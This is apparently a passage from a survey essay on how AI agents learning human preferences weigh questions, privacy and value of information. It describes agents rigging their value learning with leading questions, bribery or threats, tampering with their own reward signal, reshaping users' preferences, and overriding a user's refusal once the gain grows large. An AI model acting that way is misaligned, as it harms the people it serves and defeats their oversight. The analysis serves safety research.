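Ben's answer will move Rob's probability for the seaside from 50% to either 90% or 10%, and the average is still 50%. Suppose Rob words the question to favour the seaside, so that Ben says "seaside" 98% of the time if his mother prefers it and 60% of the time if she doesn't. Rob will hear "seaside" more often, but it allows for the wording and gives that answer less weight. Its probability rises only to 62% if Ben says "seaside" and falls to about 5% if he says "mountains". Weighted by the chance of each answer, the average is again 50%, but the expected value drops from 7.2 to 6.1, so Rob has a reason to ask a neutral question.

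Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) proposes a similar condition, "conservation of expected ethics", for agents that learn values. No action may change the agent's expected probability that a given utility function is correct. The chess agent would pass that test, so Armstrong also requires the condition to hold given any fact. Given that the coin lands heads, reversing the reward is certain to change the chess agent's goal, so the agent fails the stricter test.

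An agent that meets the stricter condition still seeks information about people's values when that would improve its decisions, but Armstrong notes that it has no desire for the information beyond its value for those decisions. A designer could add a bonus for learning values, but the agent would then sometimes have a reason to avoid people who might make it less certain of what it had already learned.

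### When the learning rule is wrong

The protection depends on Rob updating correctly. Suppose Rob's learning rule treats Ben as 90% reliable however Rob words the question, while Rob's planner correctly predicts how the wording affects Ben's answer.

| Question to Ben | Value Rob expects | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Leading | 8.2 | 6.1 |

Rob now asks the leading question because it expects to end up more confident in the goal that is easier to achieve. This mismatch could easily arise if engineers wrote a simple learning rule and then trained a capable planner to work with it. Armstrong lists other methods such an agent could use: choosing respondents, asking them when they are tired, exploiting ambiguous words, bribing or threatening them, or taking over the communication channel and answering its own questions.

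A different error makes an agent avoid learning. Armstrong imagines an agent undecided between valuing cakes and valuing deaths, which can produce either one cake or three deaths. It could ask people which to value, and the two answers are equally likely. If the agent judges its future actions by its present, divided values, asking has an expected value of 1 and acting at once has 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it judges each future action by the values it will hold when it acts, asking has an expected value of 2, so it asks.

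Armstrong's own remedy is to compensate the agent whenever its utility function changes, so that it neither gains nor loses. This extends the utility indifference that Carey examined for shutdown buttons. The agent then has no reason to manipulate the process, but it also has no reason to seek out its new values. It will also sacrifice anything it will later value for a tiny gain by its present values.

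Armstrong and colleagues instead suggest defining the goal by what would have happened without the agent. An agent told to maximise whatever reward people write in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. If it is told to maximise the reward they would have written had they never switched it on, it gains nothing by forging the message. This removes the incentive to steer the answer, but the agent still has a reason to investigate what people would have written.

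But the designers have to get the definition right beforehand, including what counts as a person and what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the agent can almost certainly rig it. This is a problem for any plan to start with a rough design and correct it later.

### Interfering for information and for control

Causal influence diagrams help separate the two motives. They use arrows to show how an agent's decision, the facts of its environment and its utility affect one another. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to define several kinds of incentive, including value of information and value of control. A variable has value of control if the agent would do better if it could set that variable. An agent can have an instrumental control incentive over a variable only if some path of arrows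 leads from its decision, through that variable, to its utility.

Controlling a variable can raise utility directly or improve the information the agent acts on. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives the example of a step count that an agent would like to make more informative. The agent gains nothing by forcing the count to a particular number, but it might gain by making the count depend on the facts in a more useful way.

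We can apply the same distinction to Rob by asking whether it would still gain from interfering if it had to fix its later decision in advance, and so couldn't use anything it learned. Showing Alice a false menu would then gain Rob nothing, because the benefit comes entirely from choosing the later job better, so Rob interferes there for information. In the birthday example, under the rule that whoever Rob asks decides, Rob interferes for control, because it could commit to the seaside in advance and still gain by asking Alice, whose answer makes the seaside the right trip.

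Everitt and colleagues apply their criterion to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may gain by changing those opinions. For example, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. Influence partly replaces learning in this case, because the system has less to find out about users it has made more predictable.

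The proposed solution is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so the system gains nothing by changing those opinions. But the designers still need an accurate model of the user, so the solution doesn't limit data collection. The diagrams also show only which incentives are possible, not their relative strength.

### Signals that an agent can mistake for its goal

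So far, Rob has known what people's answers were evidence of. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that has to work this out. They find that it can never distinguish the message about its goal from what the message refers to.

Cohen explains the argument in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In his example, a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen: its reward is the number on the box, or its reward is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward is then the number on the paper, so it drops the hypothesis about the box. From then on, it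 has a reason to control what the camera sees. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter argue that a powerful enough agent would compete with people for all the available energy to protect its camera.

In this case, the agent's search for information leads directly to its attempt at control. The agent runs the experiment because it is uncertain about its goal, and the result gives it a reason to tamper with the signal permanently.

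The argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about its reward at least as well as people do, plans with the value of information in mind, finds the camera hypothesis plausible enough to test, and can test it without losing much. It also assumes that taking control is possible. Cohen thinks the plausibility assumption fails for a chess program, because "I am rewarded for winning" would be far simpler for it than any hypothesis about computers on Earth. Cohen has also designed a pessimistic agent that doesn't seek information in this way. It assumes that the worst of the reasonably plausible hypotheses is true, and asks a human mentor to act for it when every option looks bad.

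Agents that learn goals by watching people face a version of the same problem. Such an agent might conclude that people act to bring about good results, or that they act to have human-like actions recorded on its machine. Cohen concedes that the second hypothesis may be easier for an agent to dismiss. It can't arise in an assistance game, which is defined so that the evidence concerns the person's preferences. Engineers building a real system must make the agent believe this, and no observation will correct the agent if they fail.

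### Preferences that an agent can change

An agent with a correct learning rule can still steer the answer if its objective depends on a person's later preferences and its actions can change them. Its beliefs about those preferences may be perfectly accurate, but it helps determine what they are. Preferences that change independently of the agent don't cause this problem, since the agent can only follow them.

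*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first exposure is worth −100 to him and each later one is worth 100. If the system judges each step by what Bob wants at the time, the total is positive by the third step, so it converts him. It would do this even if it knew exactly what he wants before and after, so learning more about his preferences wouldn't prevent it.

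Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences avoids this if he starts out uninterested. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, even if he later changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of their proposals allows only policies that every version of the person would consider at least as good as inaction, which in Bob's case leaves only inaction. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

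More recent work treats influence as a central problem of alignment. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports Kanwal and Tran's proposal that researchers concentrate on regulating how AI systems affect the development of human preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that such effects already occur, and cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what people saw in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. It also cites a trial in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised. These results show that platforms can affect people, but not that a system learned to change anyone's preferences because doing so earned it more reward.

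An agent that gains by influencing people has a use for different facts about them than one that only estimates their preferences. According to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a model that knows a user's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could work out which arguments and appeals would persuade that user. Suppose an agent, Rob, discovers that Alice agrees to almost anything late in the evening. To estimate her settled preferences, Rob should ask her in the morning, but if it gains by changing them, it does better to wait until she is tired.

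## Agents that pay for each question

An agent that steers Alice's answers has a faulty objective or learning rule, but an agent with neither fault may still ask her far too many questions. The obvious remedy is a query cost, which represents the time, effort or annoyance that a question causes the person or the agent. If the agent counts this cost whenever it considers asking, it will ask only when the answer is worth more. Rob's choice between asking Alice and showing her a false menu included such a cost, but it concerned a single question. An agent that works for someone for years has to decide which questions to ask and when to stop.

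### Paying to see the reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. If a person has to supply the rewards by judging what the agent did, each one takes work. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) therefore describes an agent that sees its reward only if it chooses to query it, at a fixed query cost $c$. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, including rewards it doesn't see, minus its query costs.

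In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans (2018) give the example of a medical trial that compares two cheap treatments. Having doctors evaluate each patient costs £5,000, and after 200 patients the difference between the treatments is tiny. At some point another evaluation isn't worth the money, but standard methods leave this cost out of the decision.

The simplest version is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Krueger and colleagues point out that the best strategy is to ask for some number of rounds and then never again. If the agent doesn't ask in one round, it enters the next with the same knowledge and one fewer round in which to use an answer. So a question that isn't worth asking in one round won't be worth asking in a later one. This assumes that the averages stay fixed and that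 the agent has no other source of information.

A rough calculation shows how strongly the price limits the number of questions. Suppose two options differ by $\Delta$ in average reward and $n$ rounds remain. Telling them apart takes about $1/\Delta^2$ looks, for a total price of $c/\Delta^2$. Settling on the wrong one loses $\Delta n$. The hardest case is where these two amounts are equal, which happens at $\Delta = (c/n)^{1/3}$. The agent then asks about

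$$\frac{1}{\Delta^2} = \left(\frac{n}{c}\right)^{2/3}$$

questions. Raising the price eightfold cuts the number of questions to a quarter, and giving the agent eight times as many rounds multiplies it by four. With $c=1$, that is about 100 questions in 1,000 rounds and 10,000 questions in a million. Questions become a smaller share of what the agent does, but their total keeps growing with the time it has to use the answers.

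The agent's losses in this hard case also grow as $n^{2/3}$, compared with $n^{1/2}$ in an ordinary bandit problem, where observing rewards is free. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024), Tucker and others proved a guarantee of this order in 2023 for bandits where observing rewards is costly.

In tasks with several steps, an agent can also skip questions whose answers it couldn't use. For example, every game of chess begins from the same position, so an agent gains nothing by asking how good that position is. Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two small mazes. In one, a corridor leads to a fork, and the agent needs to ask only about the rewards at the fork. In the other, the fork comes first and each branch leads into its own corridor, so the agent has to commit early and can use information about every reward.

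Krueger and colleagues tested a rule in which the number of times an agent looks at each reward is proportional to the estimated value of the information and the number of episodes left, divided by the reward deducted per look. In a maze with a long unavoidable corridor, this rule did better than their other methods. In a chain of ten steps with a reward only at the end, an agent using the rule collected more reward but looked so often that it had less than with the other methods after deductions. When the deduction per look was large, an agent that never looked did remarkably well in the chain.

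### Why many algorithms never ask

Uncertainty about rewards doesn't by itself make an agent ask about them. In Thompson sampling, a popular method, the agent draws one guess about the rewards at random from its beliefs and acts as if that guess were true. If it were true, the agent would have nothing left to learn, so it never pays to ask. Schulze and Evans note that optimistic methods, which treat uncertain options as better than they probably are, fail for the same reason.

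An agent that considers one question at a time may also stop too soon. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a hotel is worth 30 a night to Alice and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Rob can buy hints, each right 65% of the time, whose errors are independent. After one unfavourable hint, booking is still worth about 2.3 a night on average, so Rob would still book. A single hint can't change Rob's decision, so it is worth nothing. After two unfavourable hints, booking is worth about −4.8, and Rob wouldn't book. Both hints are unfavourable 24% of the time, so the pair is worth about 1.2 a night, but Rob would see no reason to buy the first hint without considering both together.

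Krueger and colleagues' remedy is a heuristic that estimates how many looks in a row it would take to change the agent's mind. The agent pays only if those looks would together cost less than some multiple of what it expects to lose by committing now. Schulze and Evans instead had the agent simulate possible futures. They first gave an existing planner two options, which gave a reward 80% and 20% of the time, with each look costing 0.5. With 30 rounds to play, the planner almost never looked, though an ideal agent would certainly have looked at the start. The planner made poor use of what it learned in its simulated futures, so learning appeared pointless.

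The improved planner learns within each future it simulates. With more than 15 rounds, it scored close to an agent that already knew the better option but still paid for three looks. On 25 small random problems, it averaged 60.2, compared with 55.7 for a simple rule that looks at each reward the first few times and 48.5 for a version of the mind-changing heuristic. On the hardest maze, which had a longer horizon, the planner scored 32.9 and the simple rule 42.9, because the planner had too many futures to simulate.

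These problems were tiny by current standards, but they show that the drive to ask depends on planning as well as uncertainty. Both planners started out equally uncertain, and the better one asked more because it could work out how to use the answers. A more capable agent with the same doubts about Alice might likewise find more reasons to question her.

### Weighing questions against action

In active reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a reward by trying an action and accepting a penalty to see the result. In *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) make trying an action and learning about its reward separate choices. Their agent has several options, each of which produces one of two outcomes with an unknown probability. A person prefers one outcome of each option, but the agent doesn't know which. At every step, the agent either tries an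 option and sees the outcome, or asks the person about their preference between an option's two outcomes. Trying an option adds a reward between 0 and 1, which the agent doesn't see, and asking subtracts 1.

Asking is therefore always the worst choice for immediate reward. Thompson sampling never asks in this problem, and keeps choosing among the options at random forever. An agent that keeps asking at a fixed rate asks too often, so its losses grow in proportion to time. Jeon and Van Roy also criticise agents that learn first and then act without asking again, an approach they compare to training a language model on human feedback before release. Such an agent may settle on the wrong option and never find out. In their simulations with 16 options, the agent still settled on the wrong one in a significant number of cases after taking every action, including every question, 500 times.

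Their alternative is information-directed sampling. At each step, the agent chooses among its actions, with some randomness, so as to minimise

$$\frac{(\text{expected shortfall from the best action})^2}{\text{expected information gained}}.$$

A question has a large shortfall, so the agent asks it only if the answer is informative enough to compensate. As the agent learns, answers become less informative, so it asks less often. But it always eventually asks again, because it has unlimited time to use what it learns and the preferences in this model can always be known more precisely.

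In the simulations, the total shortfall grew roughly with the square root of time. Each question adds at least 1 to that total, so the number of questions can't exceed it, and quadrupling the time only roughly doubles this limit. Jeon and Van Roy's theorem is much weaker. With 16 options, until about a billion steps have passed, its bound is larger than the worst shortfall any agent could have. The evidence that the agent asks sparingly therefore comes from an average over ten simulated problems.

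The price also has less influence here on which question the agent asks. All questions cost the same, so when this agent asks, it does best to choose the one that reduces its uncertainty most, which may be about an option it already knows to be bad. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) extends the approach to tasks with several steps by having the agent maximise the sum of expected reward and a term for information gained. Such a term can speed up learning during training, but it would give an agent that serves Alice a reason to seek answers that don't improve any decision.

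Other recent work varies the conditions under which an agent can see its rewards. In *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can press a button to turn monitoring on. It earns rewards either way but sees them only while monitoring is on, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to leave monitoring off, but the agent has to turn it on for a while to find that policy. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), some rewards are never visible and others appear only some of the time, even when the agent accepts a penalty to see them. The algorithm tested there still learned the rewards that were sometimes visible when only 5% of its penalized requests succeeded. At that rate, an answer takes 20 requests on average, which can be worthwhile if the agent has long enough to use it. Alice may not be able to stop such an agent just by ignoring most of its questions.

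### Two rules for choosing a question

An agent can choose the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, or the one it expects to improve its decision most. Uncertainty is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Suppose Rob is deciding whether to book the expensive hotel for one night, and thinks there is a 60% chance that Alice would like it. Asking her gives 0.97 bits and, as before, is worth 8. Rob's model of her preferences also includes politics, and Rob thinks she is equally likely to favour either of two parties. Asking which party she favours gives 1 bit, but is worth nothing for choosing a hotel. If Rob wants to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible, it asks about her politics first.

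*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) criticises the standard way for robots to choose questions, which tries to determine every number in a model of what the person wants. Many different sets of numbers lead to the same behaviour, so some questions only distinguish between models that the robot would act on identically. The paper's method lets designers specify when two models count as equivalent, for example because they rank the robot's possible movements in the same order. Once the remaining candidates are equivalent, further questions have no value.

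In one simulation, Ellis and colleagues had a robot arm learn where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient. It asked its questions using one model of arm, and they then tested what it had learned on another. In another test, they learned simulated users' standards for good writing from comments in a veterinary forum and applied them to a philosophy forum. By their measures, asking only about differences that affected behaviour gave better results than reducing uncertainty in general. Programs supplied all the answers, so the experiments don't show how real people would feel about being asked.

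*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) more directly compares two versions of an assistant that answers ambiguous factual questions, both built on the same language model. The first asked for clarification when this would improve its answer enough to justify asking, and the second when it would reduce uncertainty enough. With a small model and a simulated user, the first scored 0.55 out of 1 at its best, after 5.6 questions on average. The second asked up to nine questions and stayed below 0.54. The first was only slightly more accurate, and its main benefit was that the user had fewer questions to answer.

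When the user could also correct a wrong answer, the decision-based assistant relied partly on corrections and needed 3.6 questions and corrections in total. The other assistant needed 6.9 and scored slightly higher, 0.58 against 0.57. Waiting for a correction does little harm when the assistant is answering a factual question, but an assistant that books hotels this way would learn whether Alice objects only after sending her somewhere.

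A question can also fail because the person can't answer it. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that has narrowed its passenger's preferred merging speed to between 20 and 30 miles per hour. To split that range in half, the car asks whether she would prefer 24.9 or 25.1, but a person can't tell those speeds apart.

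An earlier method favoured questions whose answers the robot couldn't predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that by this standard no question beats a choice between two identical options, which teaches the robot nothing. They instead maximise

$$H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\,H(\text{answer}\mid \omega),$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits and $\omega$ stands for the person's preferences. The first term is how unsure the robot is of her answer, and the second is how unsure she would be herself. With identical options both terms are one bit, so the question scores zero. The best questions are ones the robot can't predict and the person can answer easily. People who taught a real robot arm this way preferred it to the alternatives.

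This expression is the expected reduction in uncertainty, so it doesn't solve the problem that Ellis and colleagues describe. It also doesn't protect Alice's privacy. She could say which party she favours without having to think, so the question about politics gets the maximum score. Bıyık and colleagues also prove that a robot loses no information by collecting people's demonstrations before asking anything, and note that the result extends to other passive sources. People gave the demonstrations knowingly in their experiments, but the same reasoning would favour reading whatever records of Alice's behaviour Rob already has before asking her anything.

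### How a longer stay changes the calculation

The value of a question also depends on how often the agent will use the answer. Suppose Alice needs a hotel for $n$ nights. Rob again thinks an expensive hotel is worth between −40 and 60 a night to her, with every value equally likely. Booking it without asking is worth 10 a night on average, and booking it only if she wants it is worth 18.

Rob learns nothing by booking if it never finds out how she liked a stay. If it finds out after the first stay, it can book the remaining nights to suit her.

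| | Stays never reveal her view | First stay reveals her view |
|---|---|---|
| Rob books without asking | $10n$ | $10 + 18(n-1)$ |
| Rob asks first, ignoring the price | $18n$ | $18n$ |
| Value of the question | $8n$ | 8 |

In the first case, a question that costs 50 is worth asking if Rob will use the answer for at least seven nights, because the answer is worth 56 over seven nights. Rob would pay almost 8,000 for an answer to use for a thousand nights. A fixed price therefore deters an agent much less if the agent expects to work for someone for years.

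In the second case, the question is never worth more than 8, however long Alice stays, because it improves only the first night. Rob doesn't ask, but it runs a trial on her that has a 40% chance of putting her somewhere she dislikes for the first night.

Putting a price only on questions can even cause an agent to experiment. Suppose the range is −60 to 40 instead, so that Rob expects the hotel to be worth −10 a night. For a single night, it wouldn't book without asking. But if the first night reveals Alice's view, Rob loses 10 on average that night and gains 8 on average on each later night, because there is a 40% chance that she likes the hotel, in which case it is worth 20 a night on average. For three nights or more, Rob therefore does better to book a hotel it expects her to dislike than not to book at all. Asking her first is better still if the price of a question is below 18, but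 if a designer sets the price at 50 to spare Alice from being pestered, Rob runs the trial instead.

### When the agent stops asking

The calculation also tells us when an agent should stop. Let $a^*$ be the best action on Rob's current beliefs, and let $g(e)$ be how much Rob would gain each time by switching to the best action after hearing answer $e$:

$$g(e) = \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta)\mid e] - \mathbb{E}[U(a^*,\theta)\mid e].$$

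This is zero if $a^*$ is still best. Averaging $g(e)$ over the possible answers gives the value of information. If Rob will use the answer $n$ times, it has a reason to ask only if

$$n\sum_e P(e)\,g(e) > c.$$

An average can't exceed its largest term, so Rob doesn't ask if no answer would change its action by enough to cover the cost, meaning that $n\,g(e) \leq c$ for every $e$. Rob may also stop earlier, because an answer that would change its action a lot can be very unlikely. In cases like the two hints, $e$ can stand for the answers to a series of questions and $c$ for the expected total price of the series. Rob stops when no question or series passes the test.

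Uncertainty itself doesn't appear in the rule. When Rob thought a single booking was worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, asking her gained only 0.5 on average. If a question costs 1, Rob books without asking, even though the booking's possible values span 100 units. If it costs 6, asking loses value on average even when Alice refuses the booking, because a refusal saves an average of only 5.

Bıyık and colleagues also use a stopping rule, but it compares the penalty for a question with the reduction in uncertainty, so their robot can keep asking questions whose answers wouldn't change what it does. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the decision-based rule and tests it in a game where guessing an animal is worth 1 point and diagnosing a disease is worth 10. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, one of its agents scored 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best rival method.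 With a penalty of 0.20, the same agent scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. Accurate estimates of the value of its questions would have led it to ask fewer. An agent that overestimates this value will ask too many questions even if the rule and the penalty are right.

The penalty for asking a question may leave out what Alice minds most. Dong and colleagues warn that resolving an ambiguity can mean asking for sensitive details such as medical symptoms, and say that people should be able to decline. But their agents incur the same penalty for every question, whatever its subject. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests with factual questions, the penalty depends on length. With the budget used in their main comparison, a question of under 100 words incurs no penalty, so a ten-word question about Alice's health would incur none.

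Krueger and colleagues suggested that a person could adjust the price as the situation changes. Alice could then charge more for questions about her health than for questions about pillows. Rob would still pay any finite price for an answer that it expected to use often enough, so a question she never wants to hear has to be prohibited.

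## A search engine that weighs privacy against personalisation

In the models with query costs, a designer set the agent's penalty for asking a question. Anyone who thinks preference uncertainty is safe can reply that Rob needs no such penalty, because Alice's dislike of prying is one of her preferences. An agent that serves her preferences will take the harm into account and hold back, as Rob did when it left her mail alone.

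The reply assumes that an agent can measure how much people mind it gathering information about them and weigh that against what it gains. Krause and Horvitz (2008), in *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy and Personalization*, worked out how a search engine might do this. They extended the analysis in *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services* (2014; first appeared in 2010).

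### Choosing which facts to use

A search engine that knows something about Alice can make a better guess at which page she wants. Krause and Horvitz measure the benefit of a set of facts $A$ by how much it reduces uncertainty about the page $X$ she will choose after entering a query $Q$:

$$U(A) = H(X\mid Q) - H(X\mid Q,A),$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. Only facts that help to predict her page count.

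The harm $C(A)$ has two parts: sensitivity, which is how much people mind sharing each fact, and identifiability, which is the chance that someone who knew the facts would correctly guess who the searcher is. Krause and Horvitz didn't measure identifiability in bits, because learning a searcher's gender gives about one bit whether there are a billion possible searchers or two, but it reveals who she is only when there are two.

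The engine uses whichever set of facts maximises

$$U(A) - \lambda\,C(A),$$

where $\lambda$ converts harm into bits of benefit.

Each new fact about a searcher tends to improve the results less than the one before, because the engine can already guess better what the searcher wants. But each new fact tends to increase the searcher's identifiability more than the one before. Suppose there are 1,024 possible searchers and each yes-or-no fact halves the number. After nine facts two people remain, and a guess at the searcher's identity is right half the time. The tenth fact makes the identification certain, so it adds about as much identifiability as the first nine together. An engine that weighs this harm against the benefit of better results should therefore stop after a few facts.

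### What the searches and the survey showed

Krause and Horvitz tested this on 247,684 searches by 9,523 people who had volunteered their records to Microsoft. They also surveyed 1,451 people within the company. Respondents rated the sensitivity of various facts from 1 to 5, then said how much faster a search engine would have to find their page before they would share a fact of a given sensitivity, or that they would never share it. Doubling the speed counted as one bit.

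The researchers matched the median answers to the identifiability they had calculated from the search records, which gave a $\lambda$ of about 5.1. A ten-percentage-point rise in the chance of identification therefore cancels about half a bit of benefit.

When the engine ignored harm, the benefit levelled off at about 1.92 bits after 14 facts. When it accounted for harm, it chose seven facts and gained about 1.4 bits, almost three quarters as much. The seven included the searcher's age group, whether she had made the same search before, and whether it was a weekday. The algorithm had picked her occupation first, but later dropped it because people considered it sensitive and the other facts made it largely redundant. Using all the facts about her topics of interest would have caused more harm than benefit, since a full list of interests often identified a single person.

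These results support the reply. The calculation led the engine to leave most of the available facts alone, with little loss. But the results come from an analysis of past searches rather than a search engine in use, and some details show what a privacy penalty can miss.

People were most sensitive about revealing whether they were at work when they searched. The eight facts selected in the 2008 analysis nevertheless included whether the search took place during working hours, though the later analysis left this out. Because sensitivity counts against a fact but doesn't rule it out, even the most sensitive fact can be selected if it is useful enough.

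In a median, "never" also counts the same as any other high answer. If 40% of people would never share a fact and everyone else would share it for a small improvement, the median is finite and the engine may use the fact for everybody. An agent with preference uncertainty could do better by learning what improvement, if any, each person would require.

Respondents were told that the engine would use their information for a single search and then discard it, so their answers don't show what they would want in return for letting it keep the information. They considered stored records of their searches more sensitive than their city or year of birth, and several of the seven chosen facts require such a record. Krause and Horvitz discuss keeping the record on the searcher's own computer, so that the engine wouldn't have to send it anywhere.

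### What recent work has added

Researchers can now estimate the dollar value people place on privacy in assistants as well as search engines. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports a study in which people chose between hypothetical subscriptions with different prices and privacy features. They valued keeping human reviewers from reading their conversations at \$9.45 a month for non-sensitive tasks and \$15.24 for highly sensitive ones.

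The diminishing returns also seem to apply to language models. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) looked for the least personal information a model needs to answer well. On everyday requests, they could delete 85.7% of the sensitive details before GPT-5's answers got worse, compared with 19.3% for the smallest model they tested. But when asked to predict which details were necessary, models usually kept too many. A model that makes this mistake will overestimate the benefit of personal information when weighing it against the harm.

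*Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar calculation to an assistant that serves the same person over many tasks. The assistant asks about a preference if the expected gain over future tasks exceeds the effort of answering plus the risk of disclosure. In a test with 180 simulated users, an assistant that asked nothing scored 6.29 over ten tasks. One that asked everything it could scored 4.92 after deductions for effort and disclosure risk, and the selective assistant scored 6.76 with about a quarter as many questions.

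The selective assistant may still have asked too much. Over 20 tasks, some preferences were worth asking about only because the assistant would use the answer repeatedly. It learned 80% of these preferences, while an ideal planner that knew the answers and all future tasks learned only 45%.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) formulate nearly the same reply as an assistance game in *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences*. Their proposed agent is initially unsure how its user weighs privacy against usefulness, learns from her reactions, and picks the action it expects her to value most. When she asks for an anniversary restaurant, it offers to look through her past conversations for places she has mentioned. She declines, so it suggests popular restaurants and doesn't ask again when she later wants a quick lunch. This is a position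 paper with no experiment, but the agent it describes behaves as the reply predicts.

### Alice's diary

Whether an agent will behave this way depends on how long it expects to use what it learns. As an illustration with invented numbers, Alice keeps a diary, and reading it would improve each of Rob's decisions for her by 8. Rob could never learn the same things from her behaviour, so the gain recurs with every decision. There is a 10% chance that she objects to Rob reading it, in which case doing so causes her a one-time harm of 50. Otherwise she doesn't mind.

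For a single decision, reading the diary without asking is worth $8 - 0.1\times 50 = 3$. If Rob asks permission and obeys the answer, it gains 8 in the 90% of cases where she agrees, which is worth 7.2 minus any value lost by asking. Rob should ask as long as that loss is less than 4.2.

| Decisions | Reads unasked | Asks and obeys, before the cost of asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
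| 1 | 3 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 43 | 43.2 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 51 | 50.4 | 0 |
| 20 | 155 | 144 | 0 |

With seven or more decisions, the diary is worth at least 56, which is more than the harm of 50. A pure maximiser would then read it whether or not Alice agreed, so it has no reason to ask her. It would do this even though it had counted the harm correctly. Making the harm twenty times larger only delays this until the 126th decision, which a personal assistant might reach within months.

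A defender of the reply can reasonably answer that if Alice knows how much the diary would help and still refuses, her refusal suggests that she minds more than Rob thought. Suppose the harm to someone who objects is equally likely to be 50 or 500, and Alice weighs it against the benefit before she answers. With seven decisions ahead, the benefit is 56, so she refuses only if the harm is 500. Reading unasked is worth $56 - 0.1\times 275 = 28.5$, while asking is worth $0.95\times 56 - 0.05\times 50 = 50.7$, so Rob has a strong reason to ask and to obey. This is the off-switch argument, and it works because Rob is unsure how large the harm is.

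But the protection ends once the benefit exceeds the largest harm that Rob considers possible, here at the 63rd decision. It also fails if Rob decides that Alice refuses out of habit or doesn't understand the benefit. The benefit can overtake the harm because the harm occurs only once. If Alice suffered a harm of 10 every time Rob used what it had read, the harm would always exceed the gain of 8, and Rob would obey a refusal however long it worked for her. Wang and colleagues' formula also subtracts the risk of disclosure once but adds up the gains, so the case for learning a private fact grows with time in their model too.

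### A price or a rule

A designer could instead forbid Rob to read the diary without permission. With 20 decisions ahead, this rule yields 144 by Rob's own measure, minus the burden of asking, while reading unasked yields 155. The loss of 11 comes entirely from the one case in ten where Alice refuses and Rob obeys. Most people would probably accept that loss, because the right to refuse is worth little if a sufficiently useful assistant can ignore it.

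The rule also restores Rob's reason to ask. If Rob can read the diary only with permission, asking is worth 7.2 for every future decision, so its value grows over time instead of shrinking.

Krause and Horvitz describe an alternative in which the engine gets as much benefit as it can while keeping the harm below a fixed limit. The limit might require each searcher to remain indistinguishable from at least a certain number of others. They note that this would guarantee protection for each user. Weighing harm against benefit, by contrast, allows a large harm to one person if the average benefit is high enough.

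Recent designs often combine the two. Wang and colleagues' assistant weighs the questions it may ask, but drops any question that someone refuses to answer. In *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), the agent weighs a question's value against its burden, but only a verified act of consent or withdrawal by the user can change what the agent is allowed to do. Under that rule, Rob couldn't conclude from Alice's cheerful mood that she would probably have agreed. Ranked objectives could also enforce such a rule if protecting privacy ranked above the task.

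A rule based on consent gives the agent a reason to obtain it. With 20 decisions ahead, Rob would value turning a refusal into a yes at $160 - 50 = 110$, even if Alice minds as much as before. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for the rate at which people consent could learn to pressure them into sharing too much, perhaps with exaggerated explanations. They suggest rewarding it for describing the data use accurately, whatever the user decides. Forbidding the agent to ask again after a refusal would at least prevent nagging.

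### When the agent misjudges the harm

Suppose asking Alice lowers the payoff by 1, and Rob thinks there is a 2% chance that she objects when the chance is really 10%. For one decision, Rob values reading the diary without asking at 7 and asking first at $0.98\times 8 - 1 = 6.84$, so it reads the diary. The true values are 3 and 6.2, so asking would have been better, and it would have shown Rob whether she objects.

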